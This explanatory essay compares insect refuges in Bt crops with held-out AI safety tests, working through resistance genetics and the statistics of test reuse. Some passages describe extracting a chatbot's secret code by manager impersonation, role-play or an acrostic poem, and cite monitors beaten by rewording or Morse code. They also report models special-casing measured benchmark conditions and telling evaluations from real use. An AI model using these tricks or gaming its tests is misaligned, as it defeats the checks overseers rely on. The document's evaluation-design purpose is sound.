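# Insect refuges in Bt crops as a model for held-out AI safety tests

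## Insect refuges, held-out tests and the proposed comparison

A Bt crop is engineered to make insecticidal proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Farmers who grow Bt crops often plant part of their land with ordinary varieties that lack the toxin, and this part is called a refuge. Insects that have never been exposed to the toxin survive there and mate with the few that can withstand it, which slows the spread of resistance. Developers of artificial intelligence may face a similar problem. They test a system for dangerous behaviour, repair what the tests expose and test again, and after enough rounds the system may pass for reasons that have little to do with safety. The comparison suggests that developers should keep a refuge of their own, a set of tests that nobody uses to improve the system. It may also mislead, since a refuge changes the insect population, while a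 test only measures the system being tested.

### How the toxin kills and how insects come to survive it

A caterpillar has to eat a Bt toxin for it to work. Slamti and Lereclus (2026), in *Bacillus thuringiensis and insects*, describe how the main family of Bt proteins, the Cry toxins, kills gut cells. Enzymes in the insect's gut trim the protein to its active form, which binds to particular receptors on the cells that line the midgut. Several toxin molecules then join up and open pores in the cell membrane. Water moves suddenly across the damaged membrane, and this osmotic shock kills the cell. Because the toxin has to fit the receptor, a protein that kills moth larvae may leave beetles unharmed.

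The same dependence allows the insect to evolve resistance. In the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae eat the inside of cotton bolls, weaker binding between toxin and receptor is the main mechanism of resistance to the toxin Cry1Ac, according to the review *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*.

Such differences are inherited. An allele is one of the forms a gene can take, and a moth carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent. A resistance allele helps its carrier survive the toxin. These alleles are usually rare before a new Bt crop arrives. Once the crop covers the fields, most insects without the allele die young, so the ones left to breed carry it more often than their parents' generation did. This process, called selection, makes resistance more common in the population without making any individual insect more resistant.

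Bt crops strongly select for resistant insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates these crops, lists the reasons in *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*: the plants make the toxin all season, at high levels in most or all of their tissues, and some of the worst pests eat almost nothing except corn or cotton. Those pests can't avoid the toxin unless someone provides a place without it. Resistance is called practical when it evolves in the field, makes a Bt crop less effective and matters for pest control. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives 3 cases of practical resistance in 2005 and 26 by 2020.

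### A resistant moth and a susceptible one

If resistance to Bt cotton is recessive, a moth needs two copies of the resistance allele (R), and none of the ordinary allele (S), to survive on the crop. Suppose one RR male survives in a Bt field. If only Bt cotton grows for miles around, the only females he can meet are also RR survivors. All their offspring are RR, and the crop begins to fail.

If there is a refuge nearby, it produces hundreds of SS moths, some of which fly to the Bt field, and the RR male will almost certainly mate with one of them. Their offspring all inherit one R and one S allele. When the female lays her eggs on Bt cotton, the RS caterpillars die as they feed, so the resistance alleles they inherited from their father are lost. Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019) describe this in *Governing evolution* as the biological basis of the whole strategy. The strategy delays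 resistance but does not eliminate it, because an RS caterpillar that hatches in the refuge meets no toxin and can pass R on.

The refuge method depends on several conditions. Resistant moths must be few and susceptible ones plentiful, and the refuge must be close enough for the two to meet, which is why EPA sets a maximum distance as well as a minimum size. The toxin must also kill the RS offspring, so breeders aim for a high dose, a toxin level that kills nearly all insects with a single resistance allele. Genetic models are needed to work out how far each condition can weaken before the method fails, although Guan and colleagues found refuges holding back a resistance that was neither rare nor recessive.

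A refuge can be a separate field, but seed companies also sell some corn with non-Bt seed mixed into the bag, and where a pest eats many kinds of plant, weeds and other crops can serve as a refuge. Whatever its form, a refuge also benefits other farms. Carrière and colleagues treat the susceptibility of pests as a common resource, like a fishery, because a grower who skips the refuge saves money now but uses up some of the protection that neighbours rely on.

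### Training, tuning and testing

Current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its outputs on example data. Tuning covers the smaller choices around training, such as how long to train, how to word the standing instructions, or how strictly a filter blocks replies. Developers usually produce several candidate systems and keep the one that scores best, which they call model selection. In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures, which developers then try to fix.

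All of these steps use up tests, because a test that has helped to shape a system is a poor measure of it. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) illustrates this with software that marks tumours on brain scans. A flexible enough system can memorise every scan it trained on, so that it scores perfectly on those scans but fails on a new patient's. This is called overfitting, a close fit to particular examples that does not carry over to others. The standard precaution, which Gal says every first-year student is taught, is never to train on the test data.

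That rule is too weak. Gal explains that organisers of public AI competitions often make three separate sets of questions: one that entrants can see, a private one for a running leaderboard, and another private one for the final result. The third exists because entrants can overfit to the leaderboard questions without ever reading them, by repeatedly submitting new versions and keeping each change that improves their score.

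Developers therefore have to keep a held-out set of test items out of tuning, model selection and red-team iteration as well as training. The practice set is everything they may use freely to improve the system. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) gives a clear example of this division. Over three rounds, language models revised their own harness, the software through which a model works on a task. For each of eight programming-language subsets, scores on 20 coding tasks guided the revisions. The experimenters did not use another 50 tasks to propose, score or choose changes, and ran them once, at the end.

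### Refusing the known attacks

Suppose a furniture shop puts a chat assistant on its website and tells it never to reveal the staff discount code. A red team finds twenty messages that get the code out of it. In some, the sender pretends to be the manager. In others, the sender asks the assistant to play a story character who knows the code. The developers train the assistant on these twenty messages until it refuses every one.

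Two quite different things could have happened. The assistant may now keep the code to itself whoever asks and however they ask. Or it may have picked up a cheaper rule, something like "refuse if the message mentions a manager or a story". The score is twenty out of twenty either way. Then a customer requests a short poem in which the first letters of the lines spell out the code, and the assistant with the cheap rule obliges. (It will also turn away an honest shopper who only wants to complain to the manager.)

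Keeping tests secret helps only when they differ from the known ones in a way that matters. Suppose the red team had written forty messages and held back half. If some of the held-back messages used other tricks, the simple rule would fail on them and the shop would find out before its customers did. If they only repeated the manager and story tricks, the assistant would pass again and the shop would learn nothing new.

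Real safety filters show this kind of shallowness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) cites earlier findings that they rely on keywords and change their verdict when someone rewords a request. The cycle of attack and repair can also go on for a long time. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a hypothetical series of rounds involving a model that checks other models' outputs. The red team gets past it with a list of known tricks, then tries messages in encodings such as Morse code, and the developers retrain it after each round. When the red team turns to role-play, the judge in the exercise decides that the pattern is likely to repeat and asks for a defence that can withstand it.

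The measured evidence comes from work slightly outside AI safety. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading language models speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. An automatic loop timed each new version under a few fixed conditions and kept it only if it beat the previous best. One further condition stayed sealed until the search ended. Of the 53 programs that became faster under the measured conditions, 16 showed no real gain under the sealed one. In one case, every measured condition set one parameter to 2, and the model wrote a special fast route for that value. The program ran about eight times faster than the original under those conditions, but about a tenth slower under the sealed condition, where the parameter was 3. Keeping whichever version scored best was enough to produce this result, without anyone requesting it or attacking the system.

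Of the 53 gains, 37 carried over. Gallego traced two of the 16 failures to hardware that could not run any faster, so a gain that fails to carry over is not always a sign of gaming. The instructions for three tasks had accidentally revealed the sealed condition, and some models wrote a special route for that condition too and passed. When Gallego reran those tasks without the giveaway, those special routes disappeared.

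### The proposal

The proposal is for evaluators to reserve some safety tests before work on a system begins, and for no one to optimise against them. This rules out training or tuning on the reserved tests, using their scores to choose between candidate models, and letting a red team refine its attacks on them. Developers may use the practice set freely. The scores on the reserved tests should then remain informative when attacks and failures change.

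That last sentence contains two claims. The first is that the scores accurately reflect the kinds of failure the tests cover, because nobody has tuned the system to pass those tests. This follows fairly directly from holding the set out, provided people really do hold it out. The second is that the scores are also informative about attacks no one has thought of yet, which secrecy alone cannot ensure. Twenty messages written by one team in one month will tend to share that team's blind spots, even if they are kept secret.

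No published work appears to develop the comparison between Bt refuges and held-out AI tests. The closest is probably Chassang (2026), *Interactive Alignment*, an economist's study of populations of AI agents whose guiding principles evolve under competition. Chassang borrows several lessons from antibiotic resistance, including the use of "reserve" antibiotics, which doctors hold back for cases where other drugs are inadequate. He suggests keeping some models for monitoring and intervention more capable than the agents in wide use, so that those agents have had no chance to adapt to them. The proposal concerns defences rather than tests, but a reserve drug is in one respect closer to a held-out test than a refuge is, because it stays useful by being kept away from its eventual target.

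A refuge delays resistance only if its moths can cross into the Bt field and mate with the resistant moths there. A held-out test, by contrast, has to stay separate from training, because its score stops being informative once its items, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data (contamination). The proposal therefore raises two separate questions, whether something in AI development plays the role of the susceptible mates and whether held-out tests work for statistical reasons that do not depend on the biology. Those statistical reasons could also fail in ways that have no counterpart among moths. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) includes the finding that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, and hiding the questions would not obviously prevent that. If the biological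 mechanism does not carry over but the statistical reasons hold, the advice to reserve tests is still sound, and the refuge is only an illustration of it.

### Theory, experiment, observation and practice

The evidence for both insect refuges and held-out tests includes theory, experiments, observations and institutional practice. For insects, the theory came first. In the early 1980s, before Bt crops existed, the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik was working with mathematical models of insecticide resistance and found that very high doses slowed resistance. According to Knowable Magazine, he did not believe the result and rebuilt the model several times before he saw that it depended on unexposed insects flying in from elsewhere and mating with the survivors. Regulators wrote the idea into their requirements in the late 1990s. A theory that makes a prediction before the outcome is known deserves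 more credit than one fitted afterwards, although by itself it can only show what follows from its assumptions.

Experiments can change one factor while holding the others constant, but they can be hard to run. Richard Roush, who worked on a trial of refuges with Bt broccoli, called testing resistance management "extraordinarily difficult" in Science News' *Bt broccoli test*. Releasing resistant insects outdoors raises ethical problems, and natural resistance seldom evolves fast enough to study. To get around this, the team used a moth that had already evolved resistance to Bt sprays in Hawaii. AI experiments are far easier to repeat, and researchers could rerun Gallego's loop at any time, but the failures they find are mostly ones that someone chose to look for.

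Field records show what happened at full scale, but other conditions were changing at the same time. In northern China, the share of plants acting as refuges rose after farmers gave up cotton for other crops, apparently for economic reasons. Guan and colleagues had to use simulations and spraying records to argue that the refuges had halted the rise of resistance. Published AI scores pose a similar problem, because models, training data and tests all change from year to year.

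Institutional practice can show whether people will maintain a refuge or keep a test set private when doing so has drawbacks for them. It is much weaker evidence about whether the method works. A rule that requires refuges is evidence that regulators found the theory persuasive, and a laboratory's private test set shows only that the laboratory thinks it is worth having.

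## How models of insect genetics explain refuges

The idea of using a high dose is older than Bt crops. In the late 1950s, Davidson and Pollard found that a stronger dose of the insecticide lindane would kill insects with a single resistance allele, and suggested that this would slow resistance. According to *Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance*, a chapter in a 1980s book from the US National Academies, nobody had yet put a high-dose programme into practice on genetic theory alone.

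The first mathematical models of refuges treated them as sources of migrating insects. Comins (1977), in *The development of insecticide resistance in the presence of migration*, considered a treated area beside an unlimited untreated one. Taylor and Georghiou (1979) studied a steady supply of insects from an area without selection for resistance. In both cases the inflow could hold resistance down indefinitely, as Ringland and George (2010) explain in *Analysis of sustainable pest control using a pesticide and a screened refuge*. A farm refuge is small by comparison, and resistant moths lay eggs in it too, so the inflow usually only delays resistance.

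In *The Risk of Resistance Evolution in Insects to Transgenic Insecticidal Crops*, Andow (2008) credits Tabashnik and Croft (1982) with the requirement that a plant be toxic enough to make resistance functionally recessive, meaning recessive at the dose the insect meets. By the time of Gould's review *Sustainability of transgenic insecticidal cultivars* (1998), dose and refuge had become one strategy for Bt crops. Its working numbers were a resistance allele frequency of about one in a thousand and a toxin that kills more than 95 percent of insects with one copy of the allele.

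### The one-gene model

Suppose a single gene controls resistance. Let q be the frequency of the resistance allele R and f the share of the land under refuge. On Bt plants, every RR insect survives, a fraction h of RS insects survive, and all SS insects die. In the refuge, all insects survive. Adults from both areas mate and lay eggs at random.

Random mating gives RR, RS and SS larvae in the proportions q², 2q(1 − q) and (1 − q)². Averaged over all the land, their survival is 1 for RR, f + (1 − f)h for RS and f for SS. Counting the R alleles among the survivors, with an RS insect contributing half as many as an RR insect, gives the frequency in the next generation:

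q′ = [q² + q(1 − q)(f + (1 − f)h)] / [q² + 2q(1 − q)(f + (1 − f)h) + (1 − q)²f]

While R is rare, this formula simplifies. If h = 0, the denominator is close to f, and q rises by about q²(1 − f)/f per generation. If h is above 0, RS insects account for most of the sum, and q is multiplied by about 1 + h(1 − f)/f each generation.

These two kinds of growth differ greatly in speed. Suppose R starts at a frequency q of 0.001. With h = 0 and a 20 percent refuge, (1 − f)/f is 4, so 1/q falls by about 4 each generation. It has to fall from 1,000 to 2 before half of all the alleles are R, which takes about 250 generations. With a 5 percent refuge, 1/q falls by about 19 each generation, and R reaches one half in a little over 50 generations. With h = 0.1, q is multiplied each generation by 1.4 with the larger refuge and by 2.9 with the smaller one, and it reaches one half in roughly 18 and 6 generations.

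Iterating the full equation, without the shortcuts, gives these numbers of generations for q to rise from 0.001 to above one half:

| Survival of RS insects on Bt plants (h) | 5% refuge | 20% refuge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 258 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 17 |

Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, ran a more elaborate simulation from the same starting frequency and got 70 and 270 generations for the recessive case, about a dozen more each time. Andow's figures for the cotton bollworm in coastal Vietnam imply five to seven generations a year on cotton. At that rate, 258 generations would take four or five decades, and 25 would take four or five years.

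With no refuge and h = 0, only the RR insects survive, about one in a million, and q goes to 1 in a single generation. Ringland and George point out that so few survivors might die out by chance, but if they don't, the population grows back and every insect in it is resistant. Until it grows back, the Bt crop looks successful because the pest has almost vanished.

When resistance is recessive, it spreads slowly at first and then much faster. With a 20 percent refuge, the frequency of R takes about 125 generations to rise from 0.001 to 0.002, but only about 30 to rise from 0.01 to one half. A farmer would see no sign of resistance for most of the crop's useful life.

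### Why a small h does so much damage

The toxin in the middle row of the table lets 5 percent of RS insects live, which is at the edge of the usual definition of a high dose. Yet with a 20 percent refuge, it lasts a tenth as long as a toxin that kills all RS insects.

Nearly all copies of a rare resistance allele (R) are in RS insects, which carry one copy each. At an allele frequency (q) of 0.001, there are about 2,000 RS insects for every RR insect. If only one RS insect in a thousand survives on Bt plants, the RS survivors carry as many R alleles as all the RR survivors.

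Breeders have some control over h, because dominance depends on the toxin dose as well as the gene. *Effectiveness of the High Dose/Refuge Strategy for Managing Pest Resistance* (Gryspeirt and Grégoire, 2012) uses measurements from the pink bollworm and the toxin Cry1Ac. The value of h was 0.53 at a concentration that killed half the susceptible larvae, 0.23 at one that killed 93 percent, and 0 at one that killed them all.

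When they put these values into a model with a 5 percent refuge, resistance took 48 generations to evolve under the full dose, 7 under the middle dose and 20 under the weakest. Resistance evolved more slowly under the weakest dose than under the middle one because the weakest dose left so many susceptible insects alive that being resistant was less of an advantage. But the weakest dose also cut the pest population by only 39 percent in the first generation, compared with 94 percent for the full dose, which is too little to be of much use to a grower.

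Nobody can confirm a high dose before resistance appears, because the test requires RS insects, which can only be bred from resistant ones. Regulators therefore provisionally count a plant as high-dose if it makes 25 times the toxin concentration that kills 99 percent of susceptible larvae. Andow considers the evidence for this rule weak. He also warns against judging the dose by the amount of toxin in the leaf, because the same corn can be high-dose for the European corn borer and low-dose for the corn earworm.

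The stand-in can't rule out an allele that is dominant at any practical dose, and resistance close to that has evolved in South African stem borers. In *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca*, Campagne, Kruger and colleagues (2013) crossed resistant borers from South African Bt corn with susceptible ones from Kenya. On Bt corn, 38 percent of the crossbred larvae survived, compared with 25 percent of the fully resistant ones and none of the susceptible ones. This gives a dominance of h = 1.56. The estimate is probably above 1 because the crossbred larvae on Bt corn came from only two pairs of parents. Its 95 percent interval ran from 0.87 to 2.57, so even the low end is far from the 0 of a recessive allele.

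### Rare alleles and enough mates

The starting frequency of resistance matters nearly as much as dominance. In Gryspeirt and Grégoire's model of a single high-dose toxin, resistance took 48 generations to become common from a frequency of 0.0015, 8 generations from 0.015 and 2 from 0.15. A refuge planted after resistance has spread comes too late to do much. They cite a 1997 estimate from Arizona that resistance in one pink bollworm population was about a hundred times above the usual threshold for "rare", so it isn't safe to assume that resistance starts out rare.

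The frequency of a rare recessive resistance allele is also hard to check. Andow calculates that researchers would need about a million insects to find one such allele at a frequency of 0.001 by feeding insects toxic leaves and seeing which survive. Breeding tests that expose hidden alleles would need 250 to 500.

One rule of thumb is that a refuge should produce 500 susceptible insects for every resistant one that survives on the Bt crop. At that ratio, if mating is random, a resistant survivor has about a 1 in 500 chance of mating with another. In the one-gene model with h = 0 and a 20 percent refuge, the ratio starts at 250,000 to 1 and doesn't fall to 500 to 1 until q passes 0.022, around generation 243. By then resistance is only about 15 generations from becoming common. With h = 0.1 and a 5 percent refuge, the ratio starts at only about 260 to 1, because RS insects also survive in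 the Bt field. Susceptible mates also help less in this case, because some of the RS offspring will survive.

The rule assumes that a refuge keeps producing insects year after year. Ives and Andow (2002), in *Evolution of resistance to Bt crops*, simulated a pest that lays few eggs and found that a refuge under 10 percent could not sustain a susceptible population. Too many females flew off and laid their eggs on Bt corn, where the larvae died. As the refuge emptied, R spread faster than the simple formula predicts.

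### Distance and mating

How close a refuge must be to the Bt crop depends on the pest. For the pink bollworm, which tends not to move far, work in Arizona suggested a limit of 0.75 kilometres. In the models, however, more movement is not always better.

In Ives and Andow's simulations, keeping more adults in the fields where they hatched delayed resistance by up to a hundredfold, while the pest population less than doubled. Resistant insects mated with each other more often, which by itself speeds up resistance, but two other effects outweighed this. Fewer susceptible females left the refuge to lay eggs on Bt plants, where their offspring would die, so resistance gave less of an advantage. Resistant males in the Bt fields also had to compete with many males from the refuge for the few females there.

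This fits Andow's view of why the strategy works. He thinks a refuge helps mostly by keeping susceptible insects alive, and a high dose mostly by removing the advantage of RS insects over SS ones. In his view, the many accounts that describe susceptible moths "diluting" resistance by mating with the survivors leave out these two larger effects. Mating across fields has the third-largest effect. It is still essential, but while resistance is rare, less than 5 percent of the refuge's adults are enough to supply the mates.

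Timing can separate moths that survive on Bt plants from refuge moths as effectively as distance can. Larvae on Bt plants that survive often develop slowly, and if they emerge as adults after the refuge moths have mated, they can mate only with one another.

Movement by larvae can also weaken a refuge. Mixing the seed puts the refuge as close as possible to the Bt plants, but it also lets caterpillars crawl from one kind of plant to the other. An RS caterpillar may feed on an ordinary plant until it is big enough to tolerate the toxin and then move to a Bt plant, while an SS caterpillar that makes the same move dies. This raises h in the model. Andow therefore advised against seed mixtures for nearly every pest he considered, with the sedentary pink bollworm as the main exception.

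If resistance isn't recessive, an ordinary refuge may do little. Ringland and George modelled a case in which 40 percent of RS and 30 percent of SS insects survived on the crop, and adding a 15 percent refuge delayed resistance only modestly. They proposed instead putting the refuge behind a screen that lets only a few moths through in either direction. In the model, a screened refuge on 1 percent of the land kept resistance low indefinitely, much as Comins's unlimited untreated area had.

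### Fitness costs and incomplete resistance

Resistance often has a fitness cost and is often incomplete, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. A fitness cost is a disadvantage that resistance alleles cause where there is no toxin, such as slower growth or fewer eggs. Resistance is incomplete when resistant insects do worse on the Bt crop than on a comparable non-Bt crop.

If resistance is incomplete, so that RR insects survive on Bt plants only 43 percent as well as on ordinary plants, the gain per generation in the model falls to 43 percent of what it was, and resistance takes a little over twice as long to evolve. In Carrière and Tabashnik's simulation, with recessive resistance and a 5 percent refuge, incomplete resistance similarly lengthened the time from 70 generations to 156.

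A recessive fitness penalty, which affects only RR insects, barely delays resistance. In the same simulation, raising the penalty from zero to 30 percent increased the time to resistance from 70 generations to 71. The effect is small because the penalty applies only in the refuge, and a 5 percent refuge holds only 1 in 20 RR larvae.

Resistance is more likely to decline if it also reduces the fitness of RS insects, because they carry most of the R alleles when R is rare. For example, if h = 0, the refuge covers 20 percent, and RS insects in it leave 5 percent fewer offspring, this lower fitness reduces the frequency of R by about 5 percent per generation. The survival of RR insects raises it by a proportion of 4q, so resistance declines as long as q is below about 0.0125.

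Across the laboratory strains that Carrière and Tabashnik reviewed, insects with one resistant and one susceptible parent showed no detectable fitness cost on average. There are exceptions, and they can depend on the plant. *Fitness costs associated with Vip3Aa resistance on various hosts in Helicoverpa zea* reports that, for corn earworms resistant to another Bt toxin, survival to the pupal stage showed no cost on ordinary cotton but a dominant one on ordinary corn. A corn refuge might therefore work against that resistance where a cotton refuge would not.

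Carrière and Tabashnik also examined whether these traits were associated with resistance in the field. Resistant strains survived on Bt plants 76 percent as well as on ordinary plants in pests that had evolved practical resistance, compared with 43 percent in pests that had not. The difference in fitness costs (14 percent against 30 percent) is less certain because it depends on excluding the sugarcane borer, whose fitness costs the researchers think inbreeding had hidden. With that species included, the difference could easily be due to chance.

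### Two toxins in one plant

A pyramid is a crop that makes two or more toxins that each kill the same pest. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* explains pyramids through redundant killing, in which an insect fully resistant to one toxin is still killed by the other. If resistance to the other toxin is recessive, one susceptibility allele for it is enough for the insect to die. When each resistance allele has a frequency of 0.001, about one insect in a million can survive a given toxin, and about one in a trillion can survive both.

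In Gryspeirt and Grégoire's model, a crop producing two new high-dose toxins, planted with a 5 percent refuge, kept resistance from becoming common for all 500 simulated generations, and the resistance alleles became rarer. Fitness costs matter more here than with a single toxin because an insect resistant to only one toxin gains no advantage on plants that produce both, but is still less fit in the refuge.

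A pyramid's durability falls quickly when either toxin is weak. If one toxin killed all susceptible larvae and the other killed half, the pyramid lasted 107 generations. If both killed 93 percent, it lasted 21, less than half as long as a single toxin at full strength. Reusing an old toxin is risky for a similar reason. When resistance to the high-dose toxin had already reached 15 percent and the new partner killed only 93 percent, the pyramid lasted 9 generations.

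Cross-resistance does similar harm, because selection by one toxin also increases the pest's resistance to the other. Andow notes that, in simple theory, the lifetimes of two independent toxins can multiply, so toxins that would last 20 and 30 generations separately could last 600 together. He didn't trust this result, because researchers had often inferred from the way two insecticides work that cross-resistance would not occur, and had often been wrong. Selection favours any allele that gives some protection against both.

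Later evidence at least partly supported him. *Multi-toxin biotech crops not silver bullets, scientists warn* (Stolte, 2013) describes a University of Arizona study of corn earworms bred to resist Cry1Ac. On cotton with both Cry1Ac and a second toxin, Cry2Ab, they survived significantly better than susceptible caterpillars, which should not happen if killing is redundant. In published data on eight pest species, the same team found some cross-resistance between toxins of these two families in 19 of 21 experiments.

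Even a small shortfall in redundant killing can let resistance spread quickly. *Resistance to Bacillus thuringiensis toxin Cry2Ab* defines the redundant killing factor as 1 minus the extra survival on the pyramid that an insect gets from full resistance to one toxin. For corn earworms on mature cotton the factor was 0.94, so full resistance to one toxin raised survival by 6 percentage points. If that advantage were recessive, the pyramid would still last a long time in the one-gene model. But resistance to Cry1Ac cotton in this pest was dominant, and if a single copy brings the same 6 points, the resistance allele becomes about 1.24 times as common each generation with a 20 percent refuge. That is slightly faster than the early growth in the middle row of the table. In the Arizona team's simulations, resistance evolved quickly with a 10 percent refuge and was substantially delayed with 30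 or 40 percent.

Cross-resistance also occurs in beetles. *Broad-spectrum resistance to Bacillus thuringiensis toxins by western corn rootworm* found it between mCry3A and eCry3.1Ab, two toxins that some Bt corn combines in a pyramid.

### Forecasts the models can't make

The one-gene model gives anything from 6 to 258 generations depending on the refuge and on h, and nobody knows h when a new crop goes on sale. The model is much better at ranking the conditions than at predicting a date. The National Academies chapter similarly said that general models can separate important factors from minor ones with hardly any field data, and so help researchers decide what to measure.

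Several simplifications could shift the answer in either direction. The equation treats insects as a continuous quantity, but at q = 0.001 Andow estimates that a 50-hectare field of ordinary corn holds between 0.3 and 15 RR corn borers, so the death of a single insect could matter. Hackett and Bonsall (2016), in *Type of fitness cost influences the rate of evolution of resistance*, object that models usually treat a fitness cost as a fixed loss of survival, when competition for food may change the cost. Resistance that depends on many genes of small effect would need a different kind of model.

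If a model defines failure by allele frequency alone, failure can come well before any farmer notices crop damage. In Ives and Andow's simulations with a very small refuge, the frequency of the resistance allele, R, could pass one half while the pest was still so scarce that it needed many more generations to become abundant again.

A model also cannot show that its own assumptions hold in a field. The National Academies chapter called for controlled pilot studies under field conditions. One test was whether a programme designed from theory produced less resistance than other ways of using the same pesticides.

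## How statistics explains held-out tests and their wear

The case for a held-out test rests on random sampling and involves nothing like the mating or migration of insects. Suppose a company builds a filter that marks messages to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. The filter's true accuracy is the share it would mark correctly among all the messages it could receive, counting each kind as often as it arrives. Statisticians call such a collection of possible cases, with their frequencies, a distribution. Nobody can check every possible message, but evaluators can draw 1,000 at random from the distribution, label them by hand and count the filter's correct answers.

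The resulting score is unbiased, meaning that if evaluators drew many fresh samples, the scores would average out to the true accuracy. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that this holds because the system is independent of the test data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt calls splitting the data in two the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

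### How far luck can move a score

A single score can still miss the true accuracy by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often this happens. With n items, the chance that a score misses by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). If evaluators test k systems, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to 5 percent and solving for ε gives:

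ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / (2n) )

With 1,000 items, ε is about 0.043 for one system, so the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the true value at least 95 percent of the time. ε rises to about 0.073 for 1,000 systems and about 0.094 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of systems. The number of items has a larger effect, but halving ε still takes four times as many items.

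The bound still holds when developers pick the system with the highest score. Imagine 1,000 filters that classify each message by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50 percent, but the luckiest will score about 55 percent on a test of 1,000 messages. That score overstates the filter's accuracy by about 5 points, which is within the 7.3 points that the formula allows. One test can therefore compare many systems, as long as the developers settle on all of them before seeing any scores.

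### Combining the lucky guessers

Developers seldom work that way. They look at a score, change something and test again, which is adaptive reuse. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common practice. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how much damage this can do with an attack that needs no skill. The attacker submits k filters that label messages at random, discards those that score below 50 percent, and builds a new filter that labels each message by a majority vote of the rest.

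A filter that passes this selection is right on about 51.2 percent of the 1,000 test messages. The excess over 50 percent is luck, but all the selected filters were lucky on the same messages, so a vote among them adds up their small advantages. With 1,000 filters to start from, the vote is right on about 71 percent of the test messages. On new messages, it is right half the time.

For a test of 1,000 items, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

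| Coin-tossing filters submitted (k) | Error bound if all systems are fixed in advance | Inflation of the majority vote's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | about 7 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | about 14 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | about 21 points |

The bound for fixed systems grows with the square root of ln(k)/n, while the inflation from voting grows roughly with the square root of k/n. Only the last submission in the attack used the scores, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it because the test items determined which filters got a vote.

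When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition, they used 4,000 labels for the public scores and held back another 8,000. The scoring system then used by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, gave the voting entry a strongly inflated score. The entry did no better than chance on the 8,000 held-back labels.

The same thing can happen to an analyst who means no harm. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 candidate clues for predicting a label, all of them random noise. The analyst kept the clues that seemed to predict the label in both sets, which looks like good practice, and combined the 500 strongest. The combined predictor scored over 63 percent on both the training and held-out examples, but 50 percent on fresh data. The held-out set could no longer provide an independent test because the analyst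 had already used it to choose the clues.

### The reusable holdout

An evaluator could collect a new test after every look, but that is expensive. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that instead makes each look reveal less. Developers reach the held-out set only through a program, which handles each submitted system in these steps:

1. It computes the system's score on both sets.
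2. It compares the gap between the scores with a threshold, say 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the practice score, which the developers already had.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose a filter scores 97 percent on the practice set and 95 percent on the held-out set. The developers get 97 back and learn only that the two scores are close. If the held-out score is 80, they get 80 with a little random noise added, and they lose a unit of budget. The noise keeps any single test item from affecting the answer much. This idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record.

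In the simulation with 10,000 useless clues, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting. When 20 of the clues carried a weak signal, the analyst using Thresholdout still built a good predictor.

The guarantee allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But under the proof's formula, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence requires about seven million items, even with a budget of one. The simulation used 10,000 items and looser settings than the proof requires. A safety test with a few hundred items could use the same design, but the guarantee would not apply to it.

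### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where only the best score so far matters. When a new system arrives, the organiser's program computes its score and compares it with the current record. If the new score is higher by more than a set step, the program rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise, the program shows the old record again.

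If the step is one point and the record on the board is 81, a filter that scores 81.4 leaves the record unchanged, while one that scores 82.6 raises it to 83.

The protection comes from limiting what developers can learn about the test. With steps of one point, the record can rise only about 100 times, however many systems people submit. Developers learn about the test only from the timing and size of those rises, so the number of possible histories is limited. Each history determines the next system, whichever items are in the test. The bound for fixed systems therefore applies, with k replaced by the number of systems across all possible histories. That number is huge, but the bound depends on it only through its logarithm. The record's worst error grows only with the cube root of ln(kn)/n, compared with the square root of k/n for ordinary scoring.

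The coin-tossing attack gains little against the Ladder. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so k filters produce only about ln(k) records, which is too few for a useful vote.

The drawback is that developers don't learn the score of a system that fails to set a record. The method also assumes one record per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds many accounts, the test has to grow in proportion to their number. The same problem would arise if several teams in one company kept separate records and pooled what they learned.

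AI systems now do much of this searching, which makes it easier to control what the searcher sees. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let AI agents develop models on eight datasets and told them only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. On all eight, these agents did at least as well on untouched data as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 test items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the general bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible histories.

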